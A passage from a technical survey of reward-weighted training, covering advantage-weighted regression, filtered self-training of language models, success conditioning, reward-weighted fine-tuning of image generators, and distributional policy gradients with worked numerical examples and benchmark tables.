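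Forward KL is much easier to use with recorded data, because it needs only the log-probabilities of the recorded actions. Reverse KL averages over the new policy's own actions, and the data contain no returns for most of those. *FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) makes the same switch to forward KL in a newer algorithm and gives another reason for it. A policy trained with forward KL tends to cover several good actions, which helps exploration, whereas one trained with reverse KL can settle on a few.

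### The dropped normaliser and the baseline

The loss that Peng and colleagues minimise in practice weights each recorded action by exp((R(s,a) − V(s))/β) and omits the normaliser Z(s), which the derivation in their appendix drops from one line to the next. Z(s) would be difficult to estimate because it is an average over many actions in one state. A robot with continuous states almost never visits the same state twice, so the data usually contain one action per state.

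Dropping Z(s) would not change the fitted policy if the network could fit the distribution in each state independently, because Z(s) scales all the weights in a state equally. Real networks share parameters across states, so a better fit in one state can mean a worse fit in another, and states with larger weights have more influence on the result.

The baseline V(s) has no effect in the exact formula, because adding the same amount to every reward in a state does not change the reward-tilted target. But without Z(s), the baseline is mostly what puts states on a common scale. The table shows three states with two equally likely actions each, at β = 1.

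| State | Returns of the two actions | Weights from returns | Weights from advantages | Average weight from advantages, Z(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 1.0 and 7.4 | 0.37 and 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10 and 12 | 22,026 and 162,755 | 0.37 and 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −2 and 4 | 0.14 and 54.6 | 0.05 and 20.1 | 10.1 |

With weights from raw returns, state 2 counts 22,000 times as much as state 1, only because its returns are higher overall. The choice between the two actions matters equally in both states, and subtracting the baseline makes them count equally. State 3 still counts about 6.5 times as much as the others, although all three would count the same under the exact formula. Advantages average zero under μ, so Z(s) is at least 1, and for small advantages it is roughly 1 plus their variance divided by 2β². AWR therefore gives more weight to states where the actions differ a lot in value.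 This may well be useful, but it does not follow from the derivation.

Sanokowski and colleagues keep the normaliser. They train a critic, which can score many candidate actions in the same state, and divide each weight by the sum of the weights in that state.

The baseline does not solve the problem behind the gambling counterexample of Štrupl and colleagues. In the derivation, R(s,a) is an expected return, but the data contain single outcomes, and exponentiating these favours actions that occasionally give very high returns. Peng and colleagues reduce the noise with TD(λ), which blends observed rewards with predicted values, but they use it to lower the variance of the estimates and do not discuss gambles.

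Some weights still become large enough to make training unstable, so AWR caps them at ω_max. With a cap of 10, the better action in state 3 would get a weight of 10 instead of 20.1. The cap also gives the same weight to all actions with an advantage above β log ω_max, here 2.3.

### Reusing old data

Unlike RWR, which discards its samples after each update, AWR keeps the latest 50,000 in a replay buffer. Each round adds about 2,000 samples, so the buffer covers roughly the last 25 policies. AWR then refits V with 200 gradient steps and the policy with 1,000, drawing 256 random samples for each step.

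The sampling policy μ is now a mixture of old policies, and Peng and colleagues extend the derivation to this case. The KL penalty pulls the new policy towards the whole mixture. The correct baseline becomes an average of the old policies' value functions, weighted by how often each policy visited the state, which is exactly what a single network trained on the whole buffer learns. The exact formula also uses the average return of an action under all the old policies, but estimating it would require restarting the robot from the same state many times. AWR's one remaining approximation is to use the single return it has instead.

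The buffer slows the collapse caused by repeatedly reweighting the latest policy. In the three-answer example, a second round that draws equally from the starting policy and its first update gives (0.09, 0.21, 0.70), compared with (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) if it draws only from the latest policy. A larger buffer restrains the policy more, and a dataset that never changes acts as a fixed reference model.

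### The 2019 results

Peng and colleagues tested AWR on simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard benchmark. The table gives the final return averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. SAC (soft actor-critic) was among the strongest methods of the time, but it did not apply easily to LunarLander, which has discrete actions.

| Task | RWR | PPO | SAC | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
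| Ant | 181 | 1161 | 5909 | 5067 |
| HalfCheetah | 1400 | 4920 | 9297 | 9136 |
| Hopper | 605 | 1391 | 2769 | 3405 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 695 | 8048 | 4996 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 121 | – | 229 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 2617 | 5805 | 5813 |

On HalfCheetah, AWR and SAC are indistinguishable because SAC's results varied by about 1,200 between runs. The gap on Humanoid is real, since it is more than four times the variation of either method. AWR needed more samples than the best off-policy methods to reach its final scores. MPO, the method most similar to AWR, is missing from the comparison because Peng and colleagues could not find or write an implementation that matched the published results.

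RWR did badly on most tasks, but it beat PPO on LunarLander and matched it when a simulated dog with 82 degrees of freedom had to imitate recorded trotting and turning. But on a humanoid cartwheel, RWR scored 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.76 for PPO and 0.78 for AWR.

Peng and colleagues removed the changes one at a time to find out which mattered. Removing the replay buffer or the baseline hurt performance most. Without the buffer, AWR trained only on the latest policy's data and learning became unstable, possibly because the network overfitted the small batches. Replacing TD(λ) with plain observed returns did less damage, and AWR stayed competitive on some tasks. They also varied the buffer size from 5,000 to 500,000 samples, and found that small buffers made learning unstable while large ones made it steadier but slower.

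In the last set of experiments, AWR had to learn each task from a million recorded steps of a policy trained with SAC, without collecting any new data. This setting is called offline reinforcement learning, and it is difficult for methods such as SAC that look for actions with high predicted values. They can pick untried actions whose values the critic overestimates, and no new experience corrects the mistake. In these tests, imitating the data, known as behavioural cloning, often beat them. AWR, which trains only on recorded actions, performed as well as or better than the policies that had produced the data, and about as well as two algorithms designed for the offline setting. The recordings came from trained policies, though, so imitation alone was already a good start.

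### Weighted regression in control since then

Later algorithms mostly kept AWR's policy update and changed how they estimate the advantage. *AWAC* (2020) replaced observed returns with a learned Q-function, which makes better use of old data. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a widely used offline method, learns its value functions using only recorded actions, and many implementations then train the policy with AWR's weights.

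Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) challenged that last step with a large comparison in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They trained value functions on eight environments, then extracted policies from the same value functions in different ways. One method, DDPG+BC, follows the gradient of the Q-function towards better actions while a cloning term keeps the policy near the data. Across 16 combinations of task and value-learning method, with the settings tuned separately for each, DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15. The gaps were largest on poor but varied data collected by exploratory policies. On one simulated walker, AWR scored 99 and DDPG+BC scored 191. Park and colleagues advise against using AWR at all.

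They offer three explanations. AWR's actions stay within the range of the recorded actions, so the policy cannot move to a better action just outside it, the same limit RWR had on the robot arm. Exponential weights also waste data, since an action with weight e¹⁰ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². In their tests, sharply peaked weights on a small dataset led to severe overfitting.

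The remaining explanation is that AWR gives every action a positive weight. It never directly lowers the probability of a bad action, which falls only when better actions in the same or similar states gain probability. If every state in the data is unique and the network is flexible enough, the network minimises the loss by memorising each recorded action, good or bad, whatever the weights. DPO trains on a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt, so it can lower the rejected answer's probability relative to the chosen one's.

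*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses AWR to avoid relying on value estimates for actions that are not in the dataset. It computes the advantage as the change in value from one state to the next, and notes that this is biased when outcomes are random, because it credits the action with the effects of chance.

AWR's update does not guarantee that the policy stays close to common behaviour. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) identified the region containing about 95% of a cloned policy's actions and measured how often other policies acted outside it. An advantage-weighted policy did so for 31.3% of its actions, compared with 6.8% for cloning and 16.8% for a policy that maximised Q-values with a cloning term. Lin and colleagues attribute this to errors in the critic. Some of the shift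 may be harmless, because a good action can be rare in the data and so lie outside the region.

The proposed solution leaves the cloned policy unchanged. When the robot acts, the policy generates several candidate actions, and the robot takes the one the critic rates highest. On 30 simulated tasks with an IQL critic, this method had an average success rate of 68.49%, compared with 47.89% when the critic guided the policy's training.

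Weighted regression is still used in robotics partly because it works with any model that can learn by imitation. Many robot policies now generate actions by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action but makes the action's probability hard to compute. PPO needs that probability, but weighted regression can instead weight the flow-matching loss, as *OGPO* (2026) does in one of its comparisons. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) builds on the critic-based versions of AWR to train physical robots.

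In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence compared AWR with their own method on a real laundry-folding task. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced much slower policies, which folded fewer items per hour. The comparison used the same data for each method but covered only T-shirts and shorts. They had rejected weighted regression for their own method because its weights effectively discard much of the data. Their method instead trains on all the data and adds a text label to each action that marks its advantage as positive or negative. The robot receives the positive label when it works.

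Other recent work addresses specific weaknesses. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the exponential weights but first moves each recorded action to a better one nearby, so the policy can improve on the actions in the data. To waste fewer samples, Sanokowski and colleagues strengthen the KL penalty when a few candidate actions hold most of the weight. Their algorithm also adds a reward for randomness in the policy, with weight τ. With a fixed critic and temperature, repeated exact updates then converge to a distribution proportional to exp(Q/τ) instead of collapsing onto one action. In simulated robot control, its results were competitive with leading methods that follow the critic's gradient.

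## Reward-weighted training of language and image models, 2016 to 2026

Translation and speech recognition systems of the mid-2010s learned by imitating answers that people had written. Their designers had the opposite problem to the roboticists, because they had a working supervised method and wanted to add a reward to it. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) did this by training on deliberately imperfect answers.

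### Training on imperfect answers

Ordinary maximum likelihood raises the probability of the correct answer y* and gives no credit for near misses. If the correct translation is "the cat sat on the mat", it treats "a cat sat on the mat" and a string of random words as equally wrong. Norouzi and colleagues instead gave every possible output a reward r(y,y*), equal to minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate it from y*. They then trained the model towards

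q(y|y*) = exp(r(y,y*)/τ) / Z.

This is the reward-tilted target with temperature τ and a reference model that gives every output the same probability. It also maximises expected reward plus τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, because entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from that uniform reference.

Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus minimises KL(π‖q), which requires samples from a model that keeps changing. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML) instead minimises KL(q‖π), so it trains on outputs drawn from q as if they were correct answers and never samples from the model. At τ = 0 it always draws y* and becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

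Sampling from q is easy here because the reward depends only on the number of edits. RAML samples a number of edits e, with probability proportional to the number of outputs e edits away times exp(−e/τ), then makes e random edits. An output of m symbols from a vocabulary of v has about (2m+1)v neighbours one edit away, since there are m places to change or delete a symbol and m+1 places to insert one.

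These counts grow so fast that the published formula does not match the reported results. A sequence of 20 speech sounds from a set of 61 has about 2,500 neighbours one edit away, so at τ = 0.6 the formula would leave fewer than 1% of sequences unedited. Norouzi and colleagues report that more than 60% stay unedited at that temperature, so their experiments probably scaled the reward differently.

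On TIMIT, a standard set of recorded sentences, the network transcribed speech sounds. RAML reduced the error rate from 22.18% to 19.89% at a temperature of τ = 0.9, averaged over four training runs. At that temperature almost every training target contained mistakes, and more than half of the targets for a sequence of 20 sounds had between five and nine. The gain on English-to-French translation was smaller. After training on 36 million sentence pairs, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 36.50 to 36.91 at the best of five temperatures. All five beat the baseline, but Norouzi and colleagues compared them on the test sentences, which biases the best figure slightly upward.

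RAML requires the designer to know in advance which outputs earn a high reward. Nachum and colleagues wanted the same target for tasks where the only information is a score after each attempt. They sampled attempts from the policy and weighted each by exp(r/τ)/π, which includes the correction for the sampling policy that RWR omits. The largest weights go to attempts that scored well although the policy gave them low probability. Early in training these weights varied too much to be useful, so Nachum and colleagues added the ordinary expected-reward objective. On a task of adding two long numbers, all five training runs succeeded, compared with one of five for REINFORCE with an entropy bonus. Two of the five successful runs learned a procedure that also worked on 2,000-digit numbers, although no training input was longer than 33.

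### Sample, filter, fine-tune

Language-model developers later settled on a cruder method than either of these. They sample several answers to each prompt from the model, discard the bad ones and fine-tune the model on the rest.

Fine-tuning a model only on its correct answers is reward-weighted regression with weights of 0 and 1. Suppose a model writes ten answers to an algebra problem and four are correct. If the payoff u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the normalised weights are 1/4 for each correct answer and 0 for the others. Maximising the weighted log-likelihood is then the same as deleting the six wrong answers and fine-tuning normally. The target is the model's distribution restricted to correct answers.

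Exponential weights come close to this filter at low temperatures. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a correct answer gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of a wrong one.

The best-known variants differ mainly in the filter:

- STaR (2022) keeps chains of reasoning that led to the correct answer.
- RAFT (2023) ranks outputs by reward and trains on the best.
- ReST (2023) fine-tunes on model outputs that pass a reward-based filter.
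- ReST-EM (2024) uses a pass-or-fail signal and presents the loop as expectation-maximization, the method behind the 2007 algorithm.

The choice of filter matters most on hard prompts. Ranking always keeps at least one answer, even if all of them are poor, whereas with a correctness check, any problem the model never solves drops out of the training data.

All four resample infrequently. According to *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, much of their appeal is that this allows the software to stay simple. One program generates answers and occasionally loads an updated copy of the model, while a standard fine-tuning program trains on the answers that pass the filter. Reinforcement learning systems, by contrast, need considerable engineering to keep the sampling model and the training model closely matched.

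Repeated exact updates with exponential weights, each starting from the latest policy, converge on the best answer. Filtering by fixed right-or-wrong labels finishes in one exact update, which removes all the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in the same relative proportions as in the starting model. A second update changes nothing because every remaining answer has a reward of 1. Real training repeats the loop because each round uses only a few samples per prompt and the model fits them imperfectly.

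*Agent Q* (2024), a study of web agents, notes that these methods penalise divergence from the starting model only implicitly, by limiting the number of rounds, and that they tend to do worse than full reinforcement learning at text generation, particularly reasoning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that discarding bad answers keeps the model close to the policy that produced the data, so it makes less progress before it needs new samples. Giving bad answers negative weights instead could let the loss fall without limit as their probabilities went to zero, and the model could break down.

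The loop is still in use. In each round, *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, adds the attempts that passed a check to those from earlier rounds. It starts fine-tuning from the same base model each time, not the latest one, to avoid drift. When this stops producing gains, the developers switch to reinforcement learning, with automatic checks of the result as the reward.

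### A lower bound on expected reward

In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) extended the connection to any fine-tuning on selected data, including data from people or other models. They showed that such fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) develops the same connection explicitly through reward-weighted regression.

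The bound follows from the inequality behind expectation-maximization. Let π_ref be the policy that produced the raw data, R a reward of 0 or 1, and J_ref the share of π_ref's answers that earn 1. The curated answers then follow the distribution q(y) = π_ref(y)R(y)/J_ref. The expected reward J(θ) of a new policy π_θ satisfies

J(θ) / J_ref = Σ_y q(y) · π_θ(y)/π_ref(y),

and therefore

log J(θ) ≥ log J_ref + Σ_y q(y) log π_θ(y) − Σ_y q(y) log π_ref(y).

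Only the middle term depends on θ, and it is the ordinary fine-tuning objective.

The bound can be loose. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, to which π_ref gives probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, so q is (0.25, 0.75). A new policy equal to q is always correct, and the bound is exact. A policy that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 is also always correct, but the bound guarantees only a 55% success rate. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the model to keep the correct answers in their original proportions, even though the reward does not depend on them.

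Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each example's loss by π_θ/π_ref. If this ratio were recomputed at every training step and left unmodified, the gradient would be exactly that of the expected reward. In the example, the second policy's weights would be 0.1 and 3.3, so the model would learn mostly from the answer it is already more likely to give. This weighting removes the unnecessary pressure but lets early preferences reinforce themselves. The practical version limits the weights. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, applies the ratio to each token and clips it to between 0.2 and 1.8.

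Independent results show a modest, uneven gain. In *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), Qin and Springenberg's weighted loss averaged 31.86 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.28 for plain fine-tuning. It did worse than plain fine-tuning with one Llama model on MATH-500 and with another on Minerva Math. The same paper proposes a competing method, which weights each token by the model's own probability for it. That method averaged 3.57 points more than Qin and Springenberg's, but theirs beat it by 2.45 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

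### The problem that imitating success solves

Lower bounds explain why imitating successes helps but not how far one round should move the policy. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, found an exact answer. Imitating only the successful attempts is the exact RWR update that Štrupl and colleagues proved to converge,

π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) Q(s,a) / V(s),

where Q is now the probability of eventual success and V its average under the current policy π₀. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Russo shows that π₊ maximises a first-order estimate of the improvement under a limit on the distance from π₀. The distance is the chi-squared divergence,

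χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ_a π₀(a) (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)²,

which is an f-divergence with f(t) = (t−1)². With a single state, the proof takes three steps.

1. The advantage A(a) = Q(a) − V averages zero under π₀, so the gain in success rate is

   Σ_a π(a)A(a) = Σ_a π₀(a) (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1) A(a).

2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of χ²(π‖π₀) times the standard deviation of Q under π₀.

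3. The two sides are equal when π/π₀ − 1 is a positive multiple of A. For π₊ it is A/V, so no policy at the same distance from π₀ gains more.

The distance that π₊ moves is the variance of Q divided by V². Russo calls this quantity action-influence, and it also equals the relative gain in success rate. A developer can therefore estimate the first-order gain by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to the successful attempts already collected, without generating or scoring new ones.

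The designer cannot control the size of the step, which can be tiny. In Russo's example, the choice is between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One exact round changes their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, or 1% of the possible improvement. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the better action by 1.02, so it takes about 230 rounds for the probability of choosing that action to reach 99%. Exponential weights would reach 99% in one round at a low enough temperature.

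Because Q = exp(log Q), π₊ is also the reward-tilted target with reward log Q and temperature 1, so it maximises the average of log Q minus a KL penalty. DPO's implicit reward for π₊ with β = 1 would be log Q minus log V. Russo's chi-squared description has the advantage that its objective is the success rate itself.

Russo describes the method as conservative, partly because a chi-squared limit strongly discourages moving probability to rare actions. If an action has a probability of one in a million, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows that probability to rise to about 0.1%, while a limit of 1 on KL(π‖π₀) allows about 9.5%. But the limit is not fixed in success conditioning. If that rare action is the only one that ever succeeds, the action-influence is about a million, and exact conditioning gives the action all the probability. In practice, the developer would need around a million samples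 to see the action once.

Text generation is a favourable case because the only randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens, so π₊ reproduces the distribution of successful answers exactly. If a program checks the answers and always gives the same answer the same verdict, an exact fit would be correct on every training prompt after one round. Russo shows that if the loss, summed over an answer's tokens, exceeds its minimum by 0.02 on average, the success rate is at most 10 points lower than with an exact fit. With a robot or a live website, some successes are due to luck, which imitating the actions does not reproduce.

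A filter either keeps or discards each sample, so rewards on a scale must be converted into a yes or a no. Keeping each sample with a probability equal to its reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, preserves the original objective, but developers more often keep everything above a threshold. Russo tests thresholds with 100 actions, of which 99 give volatile rewards that average 0.5 and one gives steady rewards that average 0.9. At a threshold of 0.8, the steady action passes about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so the threshold filter learns faster than the probabilistic one. At 0.99, the figures are about 1.5% and 6%, so the filter favours the volatile actions. This problem does not arise when a model exactly fits text with a fixed score per answer, but it remains with noisy scorers and random environments.

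Russo analysed only one round and left open what happens when rounds are repeated. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* proves that repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already takes. With discounted future rewards, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of that policy grows at most as a power of 1/ε, but the exponent depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large.

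### How often to resample

Exact conditioning assumes that the model fits each batch of successes completely before it generates the next. At the other extreme, Russo shows that taking one gradient step and then resampling is REINFORCE, up to step size. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* covers the cases in between with an algorithm called RE(S). It freezes a copy of the policy, samples from it, takes S gradient steps on the reward-weighted log-likelihood, and then replaces the frozen copy with the trained policy.

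Practitioners of reinforcement learning usually try to keep S small, because for S > 1 the later steps no longer follow the gradient of the current policy's reward. The analysis shows that these steps still optimise a sensible objective, reducing the forward KL divergence from the reward-weighted frozen policy to the trained one. For any fixed S, RE(S) converges to the best action if the learning rate is small enough. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of gradient steps. S affects only the length of an early phase, not this rate.

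That early phase can be extremely long when the starting policy rarely takes the best action. In one of the paper's examples, three actions have average rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.89, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.0005, 0.1 and 0.8995. The policy stores one number per action, called a logit, and turns these into probabilities with a softmax. For S = 1, the gradient for each logit is

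π(a) (μ(a) − J),

where μ(a) is the action's average reward and J is the policy's. The factor π(a) almost cancels the signal for the best action, because the policy seldom tries it. The second-best action's logit grows about 16 times as fast, so the odds of the best action against it fall. Training moves towards the second-best action and stays near it for a long time, since by then the best action has become even rarer.

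If the policy instead fits the reward-weighted target well, each round multiplies the odds of the best action against the second-best by about 1.11 (1/0.9), however rare the best action is. In this example, the best action becomes the most likely of the three after about 65 rounds of exact fitting.

In the general result, the best of K actions starts with a small probability x. With S = 1, the number of gradient steps grows at least as fast as 1/x^(K−1). With S of the order of 1/x, it grows no faster than (1/x) log(1/x). For three actions and x = 0.001, ignoring the unknown constants, these bounds are a million steps and about 7,000 steps. S has to be this large to keep the fitting error small compared with x, because a larger error would cancel the best action's gain. In simulations with 10 and 100 actions, training with S = 1 quickly reached the second-best action's reward and then stalled,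 while training with S = 512 made steady progress to the best.

A larger S can slow the early phase if the starting policy already favours the best action, and choosing S well requires some idea of x.

The theory's setting also differs greatly from language-model training. It treats a single decision with a separate logit for each action, and it uses exact average gradients, as if the sample were infinite. In a real run, an answer with a probability of one in a million will normally be missing from the batch, and then no choice of S can help. The theorems require every action to have a positive average reward, which excludes the common case where wrong answers earn exactly zero. The paper contains no language-model experiments and does not establish which of its results carry over to language models.

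### Weighting the questions

Filtering fails on questions that the model never answers correctly, because it leaves no answers to train on. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training on expert answers and using the model's own attempts only to set the weights. The model attempts each question twice, and the expert answer gets the weight 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the share of correct attempts. The weight is 1 if both attempts fail, 0.5 if one succeeds and 0 if both succeed.

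If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a correct answer has advantage 1 − p. The weight therefore resembles the one in AWR without the exponential, but it applies to a whole question. Like the normaliser that AWR drops, it changes how much each question counts, not which answer the model should give, so it shifts training effort towards questions the model has not mastered.

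Wen and colleagues start their derivation from the policy gradient, where p appears both as the chance of sampling a correct answer and in the advantage. They set the first p to 1, because the dataset always supplies a correct answer, and keep the second. They acknowledge that this substitution is not an algebraic identity, so the derivation motivates the weight but does not show that training maximises the success rate.

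They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics questions, with solutions written by a much larger Qwen3 model. The comparison included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others to the same prompt. GRPO used eight attempts per question. The table gives the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in per cent, on a mathematics benchmark and a benchmark of expert-level science questions.

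| Training | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.4 | 25.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 52.2 | 17.2 |
| Self-weighted fine-tuning | 57.4 | 26.3 |
| GRPO | 59.4 | 28.8 |

Plain fine-tuning made this model worse, and the weights helped mostly by avoiding that damage. Self-weighted fine-tuning beat the base model on MATH-500 by one percentage point, or five questions. GRPO did better on both benchmarks but required more sampling. Self-weighted fine-tuning did better than GRPO on some competition problems. On the 2024 AMC contest, it scored 17.8%, compared with 14.2% for the base model and 13.1% for GRPO.

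### Image generators

Weighted regression suits image generators because the probability of a finished image is hard to compute, and it suits robots that use flow matching for the same reason. The model learns to turn noise into an image by predicting which direction to move at each intermediate stage. Reward-weighted training generates images, scores them, and multiplies the squared error of these predictions by exp(τr), where r is the score of the final image and τ is now an inverse temperature.

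Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* that weighting by the final reward alone gives every intermediate stage of an image the same weight. If the prompt is for a red apple to the left of a green backpack and the layout goes wrong halfway through, the low final reward reduces the weight of all the stages equally, including those that were fine. They train a critic V(x_t, t, c) to predict the final reward for prompt c from the partly formed image x_t at time t. The weight becomes exp(τ(r − V)), so a stage counts for more if the final reward r is higher than the critic predicted at that stage.

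The objection is more about how noisy training is than about the target. In the standard loss, the intermediate images are mixtures of a finished image and fresh noise, not the stages the model passed through. Many finished images are compatible with the same noisy one, and the weighted regression averages over them, giving more weight to those with high rewards. With enough data and a perfect fit, the new distribution is proportional to exp(τr) times the old one, even if the stages contribute unequally to the reward. Like the baseline in AWR, the critic leaves the ideal solution unchanged but can make training steadier by keeping a few images with high rewards from dominating.

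To stabilise training, Fan, Cheng and colleagues also had to rescale the rewards, limit the difference r − V to a fixed range, train the critic alone for about the first 500 steps, and penalise distance from the original model. The penalty is meant to prevent the collapse that Fan, Shen and colleagues had proved for repeated reweighting. In experiments with the image model Stable Diffusion 3, they report better agreement between images and prompts without a loss of diversity.

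Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, give a more general account of how a reward should influence each stage. Their target is the original model tilted by exp(r/α), where α plays the role of β. At an intermediate stage, the matching distribution is

p*_t(x_t) = p_t^ref(x_t) exp(V_t(x_t)/α) / Z,

where V_t(x_t) measures how promising the partly formed image is. Image generators work with the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and taking that direction on both sides gives

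score*_t = score_t^ref + (1/α) ∇V_t(x_t).

The correct adjustment differs from stage to stage and points towards images likely to earn a higher reward. Lee and colleagues show that many existing methods train the model to match the original score plus an estimate of this adjustment, and differ mainly in how they estimate it.

If the reward is differentiable, a method can predict the finished image from the noisy one and follow the reward's gradient. This gradient estimate has low variance but is badly biased at early stages, when the image is still mostly noise. Other methods need only the finished image's reward, which they multiply by the random noise added at each stage. Their estimate is unbiased, but its variance is very high at late stages, when the image is almost finished.

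Lee and colleagues used this to decide how much sampling and how strong an update each stage should get. Their redesign of one method that uses only final scores reached 0.97 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, with an estimated fifth of the training compute reported for the original. However, they note that DiffusionNFT, a recent method related to their framework through reward-weighted regression, does not reduce exactly to the common form.

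## Minimising an f-divergence to an explicit target: f-DPG, 2023

In weighted regression, an engineer supplies a reward, and the reward-tilted target follows from it. Researchers at Naver Labs Europe instead specified the target distribution directly, then looked for a way to train a language model towards it. Their work led to f-DPG, in which Go and colleagues let the designer choose both the target and the f-divergence that measures the model's distance from it.

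### Targets that are easy to score and hard to sample

Suppose a model should include the word "amazing" in every text but otherwise write as before. Let P(y) equal π_ref(y) if the text y contains the word and zero otherwise. The values of P add up to Z, the share of the reference model's texts that contain the word, so the target is p(y) = P(y)/Z. Anyone who has the model can compute P(y) for a given text, but producing texts that follow p is much harder, because a language model writes one token at a time and P is defined only for finished texts. Sampling from the reference model and discarding every text without the word would work, but if the word appears in one text in a thousand, each accepted text takes about a thousand attempts.

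Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, trained an ordinary language model to imitate a target of this kind. The gradient of the forward KL divergence is

∇KL(p‖π_θ) = −Σ_y p(y) ∇log π_θ(y),

which calls for samples from p. Multiplying and dividing by π_θ(y) replaces them with samples from the model in training:

∇KL(p‖π_θ) = −(1/Z) E_{y∼π_θ}[ (P(y)/π_θ(y)) ∇log π_θ(y) ].

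The factor 1/Z only rescales the steps. The rest of the update looks like REINFORCE with the ratio P/π_θ in place of the reward, so Parshakova and colleagues called the method distributional policy gradients (DPG). REINFORCE with P as its reward would concentrate the model's probability on the few texts with the highest P. In DPG, dividing by π_θ lowers a text's ratio as the model writes it more often, and training settles only when every text has the same ratio, which means π_θ = p.

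Training struggled to converge in the first experiments, probably because the source of the samples kept changing. The group therefore sampled from a separate proposal model q and weighted each text by P/q. They replaced q with the trained model only when the trained model did better on validation data. They tested this on strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a fixed pattern. With 500 training strings, the final model produced the pattern about 280 times as often, on average, as the model it started from. With 20,000 strings, the starting model was already good and the gain almost disappeared. Because the setting was simple, they could also train a model on exact samples from the target. DPG's cross-entropy on test strings was within 2% of that model's.

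Some targets are out of reach for any training method. Parshakova and colleagues mention cryptographic filters, where a program can easily check a string but no policy can feasibly write strings that pass.

### Half of all biographies

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied DPG to goals for a whole collection of texts. One experiment used a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, that had learned to write Wikipedia-style biographies. Only 7.4% of its biographies were about women, and the goal was 50%. Korbak and colleagues point out that this goal cannot be expressed as a reward for individual texts. A policy that maximised a reward for writing about women would write only about women.

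Khalifa and colleagues looked at all the distributions that meet the goal and chose the one with the smallest KL(p‖π_ref). Let φ(y) be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The closest distribution is

p(y) = π_ref(y) exp(λφ(y)) / Z,

with λ set so that φ averages 0.5. This follows from the RLHF objective. With reward λφ and β = 1, this p maximises λE_p[φ] − KL(p‖π_ref). All distributions that meet the goal have the same first term, so p must have the smallest KL divergence among them.

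With a single constraint, λ can be calculated directly. The odds that a biography is about a woman must rise from 0.074/0.926 to 1, so exp(λ) is 12.5 and λ is 2.53. Each biography of a woman becomes 12.5 times as likely relative to each biography of a man, while the proportions within each group stay the same. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could therefore reach this target too, but only with a reward of 2.53 for each biography of a woman, which is derived from the constraint.

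When there are several constraints, Khalifa and colleagues sample texts from the reference model, weight them by the exponential factor, and adjust the λs by gradient descent until the weighted averages match their target values. If every text must have a property, the λ for that property grows without limit and the target becomes the reference model restricted to texts with that property.

They then trained GPT-2 towards these targets with DPG, and replaced the proposal q whenever the trained model was closer to the target in forward KL than q was. The table shows one run with the constraint on women and another with four constraints on professions.

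| Biographies about | Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

All five shares moved towards their goals, but those for the rare kinds of biography stayed well below them. Combining constraints was harder still. When the goal was for every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women, 74.7% were about scientists and 28.8% about women.

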